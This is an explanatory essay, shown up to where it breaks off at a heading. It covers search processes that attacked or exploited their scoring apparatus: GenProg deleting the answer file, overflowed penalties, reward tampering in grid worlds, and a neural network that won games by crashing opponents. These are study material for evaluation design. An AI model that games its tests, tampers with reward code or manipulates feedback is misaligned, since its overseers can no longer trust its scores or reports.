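# Search processes that attacked the scoring apparatus instead of doing the task

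## How a search process gets its score

GenProg automatically repairs faulty programs. In one experiment, its tests compared the output of each proposed repair with a file of correct answers. Weimer reported in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013) that one proposed repair deleted the answer file, printed nothing, and passed the tests.

GenProg is a search process, a procedure that generates many candidates, scores each one, and keeps or varies the best. A candidate can be a program, a neural network, a lens design or a sequence of moves in a game. The fitness function is the rule that turns a candidate's measured behaviour into a number. The scoring apparatus is everything that produces the number, including the code that runs the candidate, any opponents and referee, the reference answers, the checker, the clock, the limits and the error handling. An attack on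 the scorer is a high score that depends on a fault in this apparatus or on a change the candidate made to it. AI researchers usually call such cases reward hacking, a general term for scoring well without doing what the score's author wanted to measure. The term also covers many cases in which the scoring code worked correctly.

### The evolutionary loop

Most of the older cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which borrow their method and their vocabulary from biology. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, give the general scheme, and it is short:

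1. Create an initial population of candidates, usually at random.
2. Run each candidate and compute its fitness.
3. Select parents, favouring the better scorers.
4. Produce offspring by variation. Mutation alters one parent a little; crossover combines pieces of two.
5. Score the offspring.
6. Let offspring replace some or all of the population, then return to step 3, until a candidate is good enough or the time runs out.

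Nearly every step involves chance. In tournament selection, for instance, a common way to choose parents, the search draws a few candidates at random and lets the best of them reproduce. A mediocre candidate can still reproduce if the others in the draw are worse.

*Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) describes a search that evolved repairs for programs in assembly code, the language one step above what the processor executes. Each candidate was a list of instructions. The search kept a population of 40, ran for at most 10 generations and held tournaments of three. Mutation produced 90% of the new candidates and crossover the other 10%. A mutation copied an existing instruction to a new place, deleted one, or swapped two, but never wrote a new instruction or altered part of an existing one.

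This can fix bugs partly because repairs are often small. Most of the repairs that Schulte and colleagues found took only a few such operations, and some took a single swap. Software also tolerates random damage better than one might expect. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on GenProg, reports that roughly 30% of random mutations to source code are harmless, so the search can change the original program somewhat without breaking it.

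The feedback that guides this search is coarse. According to *Automated Program Repair*, a later set of lecture slides on GenProg, about 99% of candidates have identical test results, so a candidate that passes every test stands out. *Current Challenges in Automatic Software Repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer) describes GenProg's main loop, which stops and returns a patch as soon as one passes all the tests, so one false pass is enough to end a run with a wrong answer.

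### Searches that work differently

Random search is the simplest related method. It draws candidates independently, scores them and keeps the best. Evolution adds inheritance, so a partial success becomes the starting point for the next attempt. Schulte and colleagues accordingly describe their method as "guided random search".

Look-ahead search, which game-playing programs use, runs each time the program has to move. The program tries out many candidates, each a sequence of future moves, on a copy of the game. It scores the position that each sequence leads to, plays the start of the best one, and then searches again from the new position. This method doesn't need a population or crossover, but it does need a simulator that the program can rewind.

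In model-driven evolutionary search, which is in heavy use today, a language model writes the variations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system of this type, by starting from ordinary hill-climbing. Suppose the task is to find a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible and no triangles or four-cycles. A hill-climber starts with a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if the score goes up. AlphaEvolve searches through Python programs in a similar way. The language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator runs each new version and returns a numerical score.

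In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, the evolved program searches for the graph instead of building it directly. The program has a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds in that time. This search runs inside the search for programs, and the same code scores both. A single call to the language model can therefore produce a program that examines millions of constructions.

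Designs vary considerably around this core. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model typically writes each candidate in one request, working from parent programs and their scores. The paper's own system instead uses persistent agents that run experiments on a candidate between scorings. The paper still describes the field as keeping the structure of an evolutionary algorithm, with the model replacing the mutation operator.

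What decides survival in every one of these searches is the score. Eiben and Schoenauer note that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem that an evolutionary algorithm has. A language model has more than that, because somebody describes the problem to it in words. But the description influences only what the model proposes. Which proposals the search keeps is still up to the evaluator, and the mathematicians behind *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) put the consequence flatly: AlphaEvolve "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness". (A harness is the code that surrounds a candidate, runs it and measures it.)

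A search's score can diverge from the result its user wants even when the scoring code works correctly. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs from four model-driven search systems. Some of the tasks were programming-contest problems with a public score available to the search and a private test set hidden from it. When they re-scored the successive best programs on the private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, the system ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606. This kind of overfitting is not an attack on the scorer, but it shows that the search has access to what its user wants only through the score.

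Some recent systems add a review after scoring. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which a separate AI agent reviews each scored candidate and rejects those that exploit the evaluation function. The reviewer's verdict helps decide which candidates survive, so the reviewer is also part of the scoring apparatus.

### One scoring run, part by part

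A candidate's score is the last output of a chain of small programs rather than a single measurement.

A repair tool might be given a program that sorts numbers but goes wrong when a number appears twice, along with six tests. Five are lists that the program already sorts correctly, and the sixth contains a duplicate. Repair researchers call the first five positive tests and the sixth a negative test. Schulte and colleagues typically used five positive tests for each negative one in their experiments.

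First, a compiler or assembler turns the candidate's text into a program the machine can run. A candidate that fails to build gets zero. Schulte and colleagues found that the standard tools often stalled indefinitely on mutated assembly code without reporting an error, so they put an eight-second timeout on this step and on all the tests.

Next, a program called the runner starts the candidate as a separate running program, called a child process. The runner gives it the test input, say 3, 1, 2, and waits for it to finish.

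Each candidate runs under a time limit and a memory limit, and is stopped if it exceeds either. Whoever sets the time limit must choose between measuring elapsed time and processor time. The two are nearly the same for a program that is busy sorting, but a program that waits without computing anything adds elapsed time while using almost no processor time.

The candidate may also run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps it away from the rest of the computer. Schulte and colleagues needed one because their mutations had no safety checks, so a candidate could execute arbitrary code. They did all their scoring inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the real one. Some candidates ignored standard termination signals, and the operating system's security measures routinely killed others. The researchers left out two programs from an earlier benchmark because the testing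 set-up for those programs did not isolate runaway candidates well enough. A virtual machine protects the computer outside it, but not test files or scoring scripts stored inside it with the candidate.

When the candidate finishes, it leaves its output, which the runner typically saves to a file, and an exit status, a number indicating whether the program ended normally or crashed. On Unix systems, the parent process that started the program receives several facts packed into one integer and has to shift and mask bits to separate them. Weimer's slides describe this as a nuisance in connecting GenProg to real test suites, which have their own runners that interpret the number in their own way.

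The checker then opens the candidate's output and the stored reference answer (1, 2, 3) and compares them. A checker can also test a property instead of using stored answers, for example that no number is smaller than the one before it. A property test is easier to write but checks less.

Error handling is the part of a scorer that people think about least. The candidate may write no output, the reference file may be missing, or the runner may run out of memory halfway. A careful author makes the checker return "fail" in each case. If the author never considered a case, the result depends on whatever the code happens to do. A scorer that gives a good result when something goes wrong is called fail-open. GenProg's scorer was fail-open, so deleting the answer file produced a pass.

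Last comes the tally. GenProg's fitness is a weighted sum of passed tests, with negative tests usually worth more, to push the search towards the bug:

fitness = (weight of a positive test × positive tests passed) + (weight of a negative test × negative tests passed)

Suppose each positive test is worth 1 point and the negative test is worth 5. The original faulty sorter scores 5, since it passes all five positive tests, and a true repair scores 10. A candidate that handles the duplicate but ruins the other five lists scores 5, the same as the original. To save time, GenProg often runs only a random sample of the positive tests at first, then runs the full suite on the candidates that score highest on the sample.

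Other searches get their scores from different components. A tournament between game-playing programs uses opponents and a referee who decides what counts as a loss, instead of reference answers. A look-ahead search may read its score from a counter in the game. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that in AlphaEvolve the user writes one evaluation function, which the system calls for every candidate and cannot modify. Candidates can still exploit the function through their return values, which it has to read, and the same paper mentions some that earned high scores by returning a type of data the function did not expect.

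People built most of this scoring machinery before anyone ran a search against it, or at least with ordinary programs in mind. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, observe that people write test cases on the assumption that a human will write the code. A human fixing a sorting program doesn't delete the expected answers, so nobody checks that they are still there.

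### What "attack" means here

The older searches did not plan their attacks on the scoring apparatus, although the word "attack" suggests a plan. GenProg's mutations pick statements or instructions and copy, delete or move them. The closest thing the tool has to knowledge of the tests is a set of weights recording which parts of the program run during which tests, and it uses these only to choose where to edit. Nothing in the loop represents the answer file, the checker or the exit status, or could prefer a false pass to a real one. Lehman and colleagues make the general point that evolution "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity".

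So "attack" describes an effect, in which a candidate gets a high score because of a fault or change in the scoring apparatus and the search keeps that candidate. Intent is harder to rule out with language models, since a model may have read a description of the evaluator before writing anything. The definition still applies to them because it depends only on how the score came about, and any claim about intent needs separate evidence.

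### Where the older record comes from

Much of what we know about the early cases comes from the 2018 paper by Lehman and colleagues. The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in digital evolution, the field that runs evolutionary processes inside computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the paper gives first-hand accounts of cases that had mostly spread by word of mouth at conferences and in research groups.

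The stories needed collecting because scientific papers tend to leave them out. When a search exploits a bug, the researcher fixes the bug, reruns the experiment and publishes the second result. For example, Lehman and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Schulte and colleagues for the story of the deleted answer file. That paper describes the timeouts and the virtual machine but doesn't mention a deletion, though Weimer's slides from three years later do. Two of the collection's four headings, unexpectedly good solutions and resemblances to biology, have little to do with faulty scoring. Because the organisers were picking a "greatest hits", the 32 stories show that these things happened and roughly how, but not how often.

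## Attacks on the scorer, exploits of simulated physics, and badly stated goals

A search can return a high score that nobody wanted because the scoring code was faulty, because the simulated world was faulty, or because the rule rewarded the wrong thing. People tend to tell all of these as one kind of story, in which a clever algorithm cheats. But they need different repairs, and only some of them are attacks on the scorer. Two thought experiments, done in order, tell them apart:

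1. Swap the scorer. Leave the rule and the world alone, but put in a faultless scoring apparatus that applies the same rule, never crashes or loses a file, and is out of every candidate's reach. If the high score disappears, the candidate attacked the scorer.
2. Swap the world. If the score survived, run the candidate again in a world without errors, where walls stay solid and energy doesn't appear from nowhere. If the high score disappears now, it came from a physics exploit.

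If a score holds up after both swaps, it correctly measures something the candidate can really do. If whoever designed the search still doesn't want the result, they misstated the goal.

The deletion of the answer file in the GenProg case counts as an attack on the scorer under the scorer swap. A faultless scorer would still have the correct answers, and the empty output wouldn't match them, so the program would lose its perfect score. This case has no simulated world to swap, because the program ran on a real computer and deleted an actual file.

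### Free energy

Some of the best-known physics exploits come from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that drove their joints. In the swimming experiments, a creature's score depended on its speed through simulated water.

A simulator cannot follow motion continuously. It works out the forces at one instant, moves everything forward by a short time step, and repeats. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims first used the simplest way of doing this, the Euler method:

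new position = old position + step × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + step × old acceleration

The Euler method treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step, which introduces a small error whenever they change, and these errors build up. For example, a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should always have the same energy, but the method multiplies that energy by 1 + (ωh)² at each step, where h is the length of the step and ω is the rate of bouncing in radians per second. If ωh is 0.01, the weight gains about 1% in energy over a hundred steps, which is too little to notice. If it bounces thirty times as fast, it gains 9% at every step and has more than 5,000 times its original energy after a hundred steps.

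Sims's creatures had muscles, and the water slowed them down, so these exact figures don't apply to them. But the error was likewise small for ordinary movement and large for very fast movement. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the energy this created drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. A faultless scorer would have given them the same high scores, because they did cover the distance in the simulated water. Accurate integration removes the extra energy and therefore the unrealistic speed. Sims's finished system used a more accurate method that also estimates the error at each step.

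The jumping experiments exposed a different bug, in the collision code. A creature could throw itself into the air by knocking the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. Sims's web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, points to a reel of "bloopers" in which the creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved simulated soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, the simulator used a rule of thumb to set each robot's time step. Robots with more cells were likely to be less stable, so they got shorter steps. Evolution cut the robots down to a few cells, which gave them long steps. During a long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator next checked for a collision. The simulator then pushed them back up, which added energy and made the robots vibrate. The vibration carried them quickly across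 the ground.

The length of the time step matters a lot. A cell falling at one metre per second moves one millimetre in a thousandth of a second, and ten millimetres in a hundredth. If the correcting force grows in proportion to depth, as a spring's does, ten times the depth stores a hundred times the energy. In Cheney's exploit, unlike that of Sims's swimmers, the robot's own design also determined how accurate its test was.

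NERO, a video game released in 2005, let players train robot soldiers by evolution while the game was running. Players put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. During development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the commercial game engine and took them straight up the walls. Once the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to go around.

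Every new simulator can introduce new flaws for a search process to exploit. Several groups rebuilt Sims's experiments on ordinary PCs with off-the-shelf physics engines, and *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which surveys their work, warns that those engines have deficiencies too.

A fault in the simulated world doesn't always produce an exploit. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot arm to a target in mid-air when the search began to take five times as long as before. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm couldn't turn directly towards distant targets. The networks still reached them by turning the elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. A network tuned to the broken arm might well do badly in a repaired simulator,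 and a careless use of the world swap would then wrongly count its solution as an exploit. The swap only gives the right answer if the fault helped to produce the score, and here the fault made the task harder.

### Creatures that fall over

Sims scored his creatures on land by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Before any of them walked, evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that toppled over instead of using legs, some of them adding a somersault to travel further.

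A rigid tower that tips over about its base moves its centre of mass sideways by roughly half its height, so doubling the height doubles the average speed over the ten seconds. A taller body is also a much smaller change to evolve than a working leg. The apparatus measured the speed correctly, and a real tower would fall in much the same way, so the score did not depend on an error in the scorer or the simulated physics. Sims had rewarded speed but wanted locomotion. The fix was to let each creature settle with its muscles switched off until it could fall no further, and then start measuring.

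Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with different software, had to fix a scoring rule more than once. Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Many runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that did jump, rising about 7 centimetres. Others produced a motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high to begin with. Krcah then changed the rule to score the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest. A motionless tower now scored nothing, but some creatures scored almost ten times higher than before. These had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole, which was the block that had started lowest, off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot high into the air.

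Engineering problems provide less dramatic examples. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that beat the best published designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, scoring each layout by a standard criterion from geophysics. The high-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, and an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them. Lehman and colleagues reasonably conclude that experts know many things they never think to write into a rule, and the limit on a lens's thickness is one example.

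### A circuit that used the real world

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit doesn't belong with the creatures above, though it often appears in the same lists. Thompson evolved the wiring of a reconfigurable chip, testing candidates on the physical chip instead of in a simulation. The task was to tell a high-frequency square wave from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations a circuit did this perfectly.

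Thompson's circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson switched off parts that were not wired to the main circuit, performance got worse, apparently because those parts had been influencing the rest through some electromagnetic coupling.

Neither swap changes the score. The measurement was correct, and the test took place in the real world, where the coupling is a real physical effect even if no engineer would have used it in a design. The circuit also did the task, so on the plainest reading nothing went wrong. For a manufacturer who needed a circuit that works on every chip and in any weather, the goal would have been misstated, because it would have had to include tests on several chips at several temperatures.

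### Where the line blurs

The swaps depend on distinguishing the scorer from the world. In a simulation both are software, often in the same program, and some cases fall on the boundary between them.

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher, used evolution to write control programs for a system that stops landing aircraft. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, describes a runway, although Lehman and colleagues put the system on an aircraft carrier. The incoming aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program chooses a new brake pressure for the drums for every ten metres of cable. A simulator calculates the aircraft's position, speed and deceleration, and the forces involved. Separate fitness code turns readings from the simulator into penalties, so a perfect program scores zero. In the published version, the aircraft had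 to stop within 335 metres, with the force on the cable under 360 kilonewtons and the pilot's deceleration under 2.8 g. The hook also had a limit, which depended on the aircraft's mass and speed.

Feldt expected a long search, but evolution almost immediately produced nearly perfect programs that could apparently stop heavy bombers with ease. The task is hard, and in the 1998 experiment the best of 80 evolved programs still failed 392 of 10,000 test landings. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The programs were braking so violently that the number for the force became too large to store and rolled over to zero. With zero force, the simulator calculated no strain on the hook, the cable or the pilot, so the programs received no penalty.

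This looks like a physics exploit, but it could be an attack on the scorer, depending on what else in the simulator used the variable that overflowed. The penalty code correctly scored the force of zero it received, and with sound arithmetic the same program would have broken every limit. But if the 1997 score included the stopping distance, as the published one did, an aircraft with no force on it would have rolled past the end of the system and earned a heavy penalty. So perhaps the number that overflowed was used only to compute the penalties, while another number in the program slowed the aircraft. In that case, the error was in the scoring apparatus. Lehman and colleagues place the error in the force calculation at the hook, which fits either reading. The distinction made no practical difference to Feldt, who later wrote that the environment for evaluating programs must be free from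 errors because it is "a single point of failure".

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The search scored each arrangement by its energy, which was calculated with a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. It put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's side asked why the physics model hadn't covered the case. A patch stopped atoms from sharing a position, but the next run found arrangements with excellent scores that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

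Here the energy model is both the world and the scorer, so how to classify the case depends on how one words the rule. If the rule is "find the real arrangement with the lowest energy", the case is an attack on the scorer, because a faultless scorer would give the superposed atoms a terrible mark. If the rule is "minimise this formula", the arrangement meets it, and the physicists misstated their goal. If the formula counts as a small simulated world, the case is a physics exploit.

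It helps to classify these cases by whether the software held a more accurate value that the scorer misreported. GenProg's did, because the correct answers existed until the candidate deleted them. Feldt's may have, if it used one number to move the aircraft and sent another to the penalty code. Punch's did not, because the formula's output was the only energy value it had. The error was in how the formula modeled carbon, not in how the software recorded the result, so "physics exploit" is the least bad label for that case.

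In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved neural networks to play the Atari game Q\*bert from the pixels on the screen. The player hops around a pyramid of platforms to earn points. In each round, the search made 798 altered copies of a network with about 1.7 million parameters, let each copy play, and blended the 50 best into the network to be copied in the next round.

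One of the resulting networks finished the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the platforms blink and gave the network close to a million points before time ran out. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best was around 24,000, and even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug. The same network got a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation games, which brought its average down to about 263,000.

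The benchmark's rule was the game's own score, and the game did award those points, so swapping in a faultless scorer changes nothing. By contrast, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that in a few games, including Video Pinball and Defender, the emulator sends a reward of minus one million when the score reaches one million. A nearly perfect player repeatedly drops back to zero, and a weaker one can end up with the higher reported score. A faultless scorer would put the two in the right order, so this error is in the scoring apparatus.

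Swapping the world removes the Q\*bert score, because in a corrected game the second level starts and the flood of points stops. By the two tests, then, the network exploited its world, although no physics was involved. This result is awkward because Q\*bert isn't a simulation of anything. The only standard for a "faultless" Q\*bert is what its designers meant, whereas a simulated swimmer can be checked against real water. If the task was to score as many points as possible in the game as sold, the network did it better than anyone before. NERO's wall-walkers raise the same doubt in a milder form, because the players had clearly built the walls as obstacles.

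The same experiment produced another Q\*bert strategy, and the two accounts of it differ. The player jumps off the edge to lure an enemy into following, and repeats this for as long as the game lasts. Lehman and colleagues call this a known bug, in which the game fails to count the player's death as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player does lose a life, but earns enough points from the kill to win an extra one. If that is right, the game worked as designed and the strategy is legal, but points were the wrong score for anyone who wanted the level completed.

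The boundaries therefore depend partly on how a case is described. The simulator is also code that runs the candidate, so it can be mistaken for part of the scoring apparatus. This section counts software as "world" when it stands in for the things the task is about, such as water, carbon or the pyramid in Q\*bert, and as "scorer" when it feeds inputs to the candidate or times, compares, judges or records the results. Most cases are easy to classify under this convention.

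### What the differences amount to

| | Attack on the scorer | Physics exploit | Misstated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries over to reality | No useful behaviour, though any damage to files or programs is real | The behaviour, but without its high score | The behaviour and its high score |
| Who is deceived | Anyone who reads the score, about what the candidate did | Anyone who expects the result to work outside the simulation | Only the author of the rule, about what it rewards |
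| How to repair it | Correct the scoring code or put it out of reach | Improve the simulation, or exclude the conditions in which it breaks down | Write a different rule |
| Where else the same trick works | Any task that shares the scoring code | Tasks in the same simulator where the error helps | Tasks with a similar rule |

The three kinds of problem differ most in how one knows when a repair is finished. A scoring bug usually has a definite right answer. For example, a sorting test should fail if the reference file is missing. A simulation is an approximation, so fixing one error always leaves others. Cheney's team had to raise the minimum size of the robots, add damping at the ground and change the calculation of the time step. Punch's physicists gave up after a single patch. Misstated goals can be worse, because the author has to find out what they wanted and often learns it only by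 disliking the results, as Krcah did.

That kind of discovery can be useful in itself. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) proposed evolving programs early in a project to probe its requirements. For example, none of 400 evolved aircraft controllers exceeded the limit on the cable, which suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough.

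These three kinds of tricks differ in how many tasks they work on, which is the difference most relevant to attacks on the scorer. Falling over scores well when the goal is speed but doesn't help with designing a lens. Energy gained from an inaccurate integrator helps with swimming and probably with other kinds of movement, but only inside that simulator. Deleting the answer file works for both a sorting program and a spelling checker if they run under the same test code, even if the candidate can do neither task.

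### Other ways of dividing the cases

Lehman and colleagues instead divide the unwanted results in their collection by what the researcher learned, either that the rule was wrong or that the code had a bug. The first heading, "misspecified fitness functions", covers Sims's falling towers, Punch's atoms and GenProg's deleted answer file. The second, "unintended debugging", includes Sims's swimmers, Feldt's overflow, Q\*bert and a tic-tac-toe player that won by crashing its opponents. Attacks on the scorer appear under both headings, so counting the entries under one doesn't give the number of attacks.

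A more influential division comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) separates reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes its reward, from reward tampering, in which the agent modifies that process. A tampering agent changes the objective to fit the world instead of acting on the world to meet the objective.

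They distinguish three targets of tampering. An agent can alter the reward function itself, for instance by hacking the program that computes it. If human feedback trains the reward function, the agent can interfere with that feedback by manipulating the person or preventing them from responding. It can also corrupt the reward function's input, as when a robot sticks a picture in front of its camera so that the job appears finished.

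Their running example is a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The reward at each moment is

reward = diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a version in which the reward rule is written on the grid in words that the agent can push around. Rocks are more plentiful than diamonds, so the agent does best by first pushing the words until rocks earn the reward, and then collecting rocks. A standard learning agent quickly discovered this. As an example from outside the laboratory, they cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario. The right sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code, which could in principle rewrite the score.

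Everitt and Hutter analyse such cases with causal diagrams. One path leads from the agent's action to the state of the world (a diamond arrives in the goal area) and then to the reward. Another leads from the action to the reward function and then to the reward. Tampering with the reward function uses the second path. Swapping in a faultless scorer that no candidate can alter amounts to cutting that path and checking whether the reward remains.

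The two divisions agree on the extreme cases but differ on some in between. Sims's falling towers are reward gaming. The agent that rewrites its rule is both tampering and attacking the scorer. But a candidate can attack the scorer without modifying anything. If it triggers an existing fault and leaves every file unchanged, it is gaming by Everitt and Hutter's definition and attacking the scorer by the scorer swap. In GenProg's deletion, the candidate both changed the apparatus and benefited from a scorer that was already fail-open.

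Physics exploits have no obvious place in the scheme. Sims's twitching swimmers got their reward through the state of the world, as intended, and the process that computed the reward was correct. The error was in how the simulator turned actions into states, which the distinction between gaming and tampering doesn't cover.

Corrupted inputs are hard to classify even within the scheme. The 2019 paper lists them under tampering. A later version, which Everitt and Hutter wrote with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, also describes them as a kind of gaming, in which an intact reward function gives the wrong reward because its input is false. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a picture taped over a camera leaves the reward program untouched but still ruins the measurement. The scorer swap avoids the dispute because the camera is part of the apparatus, and a faultless camera would have shown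 that the job was unfinished.

Related definitions are broader. *REALab* (2020) presents a test environment for tampering, which it defines as interference with anything that represents or communicates the intended objective. It drops the usual assumption that feedback reaches the agent intact. DeepMind (2020) uses the term specification gaming for exploiting any loophole in the specification without achieving the intended outcome. Its specification includes the environment as well as the reward function, so the term covers exploits of both a faulty physics integrator and a bad rule. That suits a general warning about task design, but a researcher with a suspicious score still has to find out which part to fix.

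The line between exploiting and modifying matters most for an agent that plans, because it might work out in advance that changing its reward function would increase its reward. Everitt and colleagues propose that such an agent judge every plan by its current reward function, so that a plan to rewrite the function and then collect rocks looks worthless. In their grid world, an agent built this way left the words alone and collected diamonds. An evolutionary search runs each candidate before judging it, so it reads the score from an apparatus that the candidate may already have altered.

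## Winning because the opponent's program crashed

When two programs play each other for a score, each is part of the apparatus that measures the other. If one stops working in the middle of a game, the referee usually awards a win by forfeit to the program that is still running, regardless of the position on the board. In 1997, at the University of Texas at Austin, an evolved player won games this way by making its opponents run out of memory.

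### The tournament

Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate class in artificial intelligence whose final project was a five-in-a-row competition. The game is a larger relative of tic-tac-toe in which the first player to line up five marks wins. In this version, the board had no edges. According to Lehman and colleagues, students could use any technique, and most submitted ordinary look-ahead programs. One entry was a neural network evolved with a method called SANE. The network took in a representation of the board and output its next move, which could be very far from the other marks.

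Evolution produced networks that played on a distant square right away, because this won a lot of games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the match.

The only first-hand account is a single paragraph, published 21 years after the event. It omits the student's name, the size of any move, the machines' memory and the number of wins, and it doesn't say that the entry won the tournament. It cites two papers by Miikkulainen and David Moriarty, who developed SANE, but only for the method. Both men are co-authors of the collection, and Miikkulainen ran the class, so the story probably comes from someone who was there. Their co-authorship doesn't prove this, though, because they may be listed for their robot arm with the disabled motor, which is also in the collection.

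It is unclear which opponents the network trained against, and this affects how to read the case. A search can favour distant moves only if those moves win games during the search, so some training opponent must have crashed as well. The student may have trained the network against classmates' programs, or may have written a practice opponent whose board grew in the same way. The second possibility would be more striking, because the exploit would then have worked on programs the search had never run, simply because their programmers had made the same design choice.

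### How SANE builds a network

SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution) is a method for evolving neural networks. It evolves the parts of a network separately instead of treating each whole network as a candidate. *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems*, a textbook chapter, describes a population of single neurons and a population of blueprints, each listing the neurons that make up one network. The search builds the network that a blueprint specifies, tries it on the task, and gives the network's score to the blueprint and to every neuron in it. It then uses these scores to evolve both populations.

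*Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution* (Moriarty and Miikkulainen, 1996) tested SANE on the inverted pendulum, a standard balancing problem, where it found working networks 9 to 16 times faster than one established learning method and twice as fast as two others. *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go* (Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen) used SANE to evolve players on a small 9 × 9 board without giving them any knowledge of the game. Within a few hundred generations, some networks could beat a simple computer opponent.

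SANE normally rewards variety. A good network needs neurons that do different jobs, so if near-copies fill the population, the networks built from them play badly and the copies die out. This pressure probably didn't apply to the distant move. The Chessprogramming wiki's *David E. Moriarty* explains that each neuron in SANE's population carries its connections to both the inputs and the outputs. A neuron that pushes a coordinate upwards would do so in any network it joined, and several such neurons would push it further, so the trick needed no division of labour and hardly any information about the board.

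### Why a huge coordinate was within easy reach

On a board of fixed size, a designer can give the network one output unit for each square and play the legal square with the strongest output. An infinite board would need infinitely many units, so the student had the output encode coordinates instead, using units with an exponential activation function. Such a unit adds up its incoming signals to get a total, x, and outputs e^x, where e is about 2.718.

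This is a clever choice because moderate inputs give fine control near the centre, while larger ones can reach any distance. But it also makes the coordinates grow far faster than the weights that produce them. The figures below are illustrative, since the account of the tournament gives no sizes. They assume one exponential unit for each coordinate, equal inputs to both, and an opponent that stores the board as a square array with one byte per cell.

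| Input to each unit | Coordinate | Memory for the opponent's array |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 55 bytes |
| 5 | 148 | 22 KB |
| 9 | 8,103 | 63 MB |
| 10 | 22,026 | 463 MB |
| 12 | 162,755 | 25 GB |

An array of 8,192 cells on each side takes up exactly 64 MB, a plausible amount of memory for a computer of the period. An exponential unit outputs 8,192 when its input is 9.01, and ten neurons that each send a signal of 0.9 through a connection of weight 1 supply an input of 9. A unit that passed on its input unchanged would need an input of 8,192 to select the same square, so its weights would have to be about 900 times as large. Ordinary mutations can easily raise an input from 5 to 9, but they could take a long time to build weights of that size.

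More memory would hardly have protected the opponents. Each extra unit of input multiplies the array's size by about 7.4, so even 64 GB, a thousand times as much as 64 MB, fills up at an input of 12.5. Only one coordinate had to be large. An array just 20 cells wide would fill 64 MB at a length of about 3.4 million cells, which corresponds to an input of 15. A program that copied its board while looking ahead would have crashed at a smaller input. With five copies in memory, the 64 MB limit falls to about 3,660 cells a side, or an input of 8.2.

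The crash depends on the opponent storing the empty squares. A program can instead list only the occupied ones. With four bytes for each coordinate and one for the player, a stone takes nine bytes wherever it is, and a game of 60 moves takes 540 bytes. Such a program would have survived the opening move and then been in a good position, because the network would effectively have wasted a turn on a stone 8,000 squares away, too far to help make five in a row near the centre.

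Even the list has a limit if it stores coordinates as four-byte signed integers, which stop at about 2.1 billion. An exponential unit passes that at an input of 21.5, and a larger coordinate might wrap round to a wrong value, much as the force did in Feldt's aircraft simulator. Integers of unlimited length solve this with little extra memory, since the number of digits grows only in proportion to the input.

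### "A crash is a loss"

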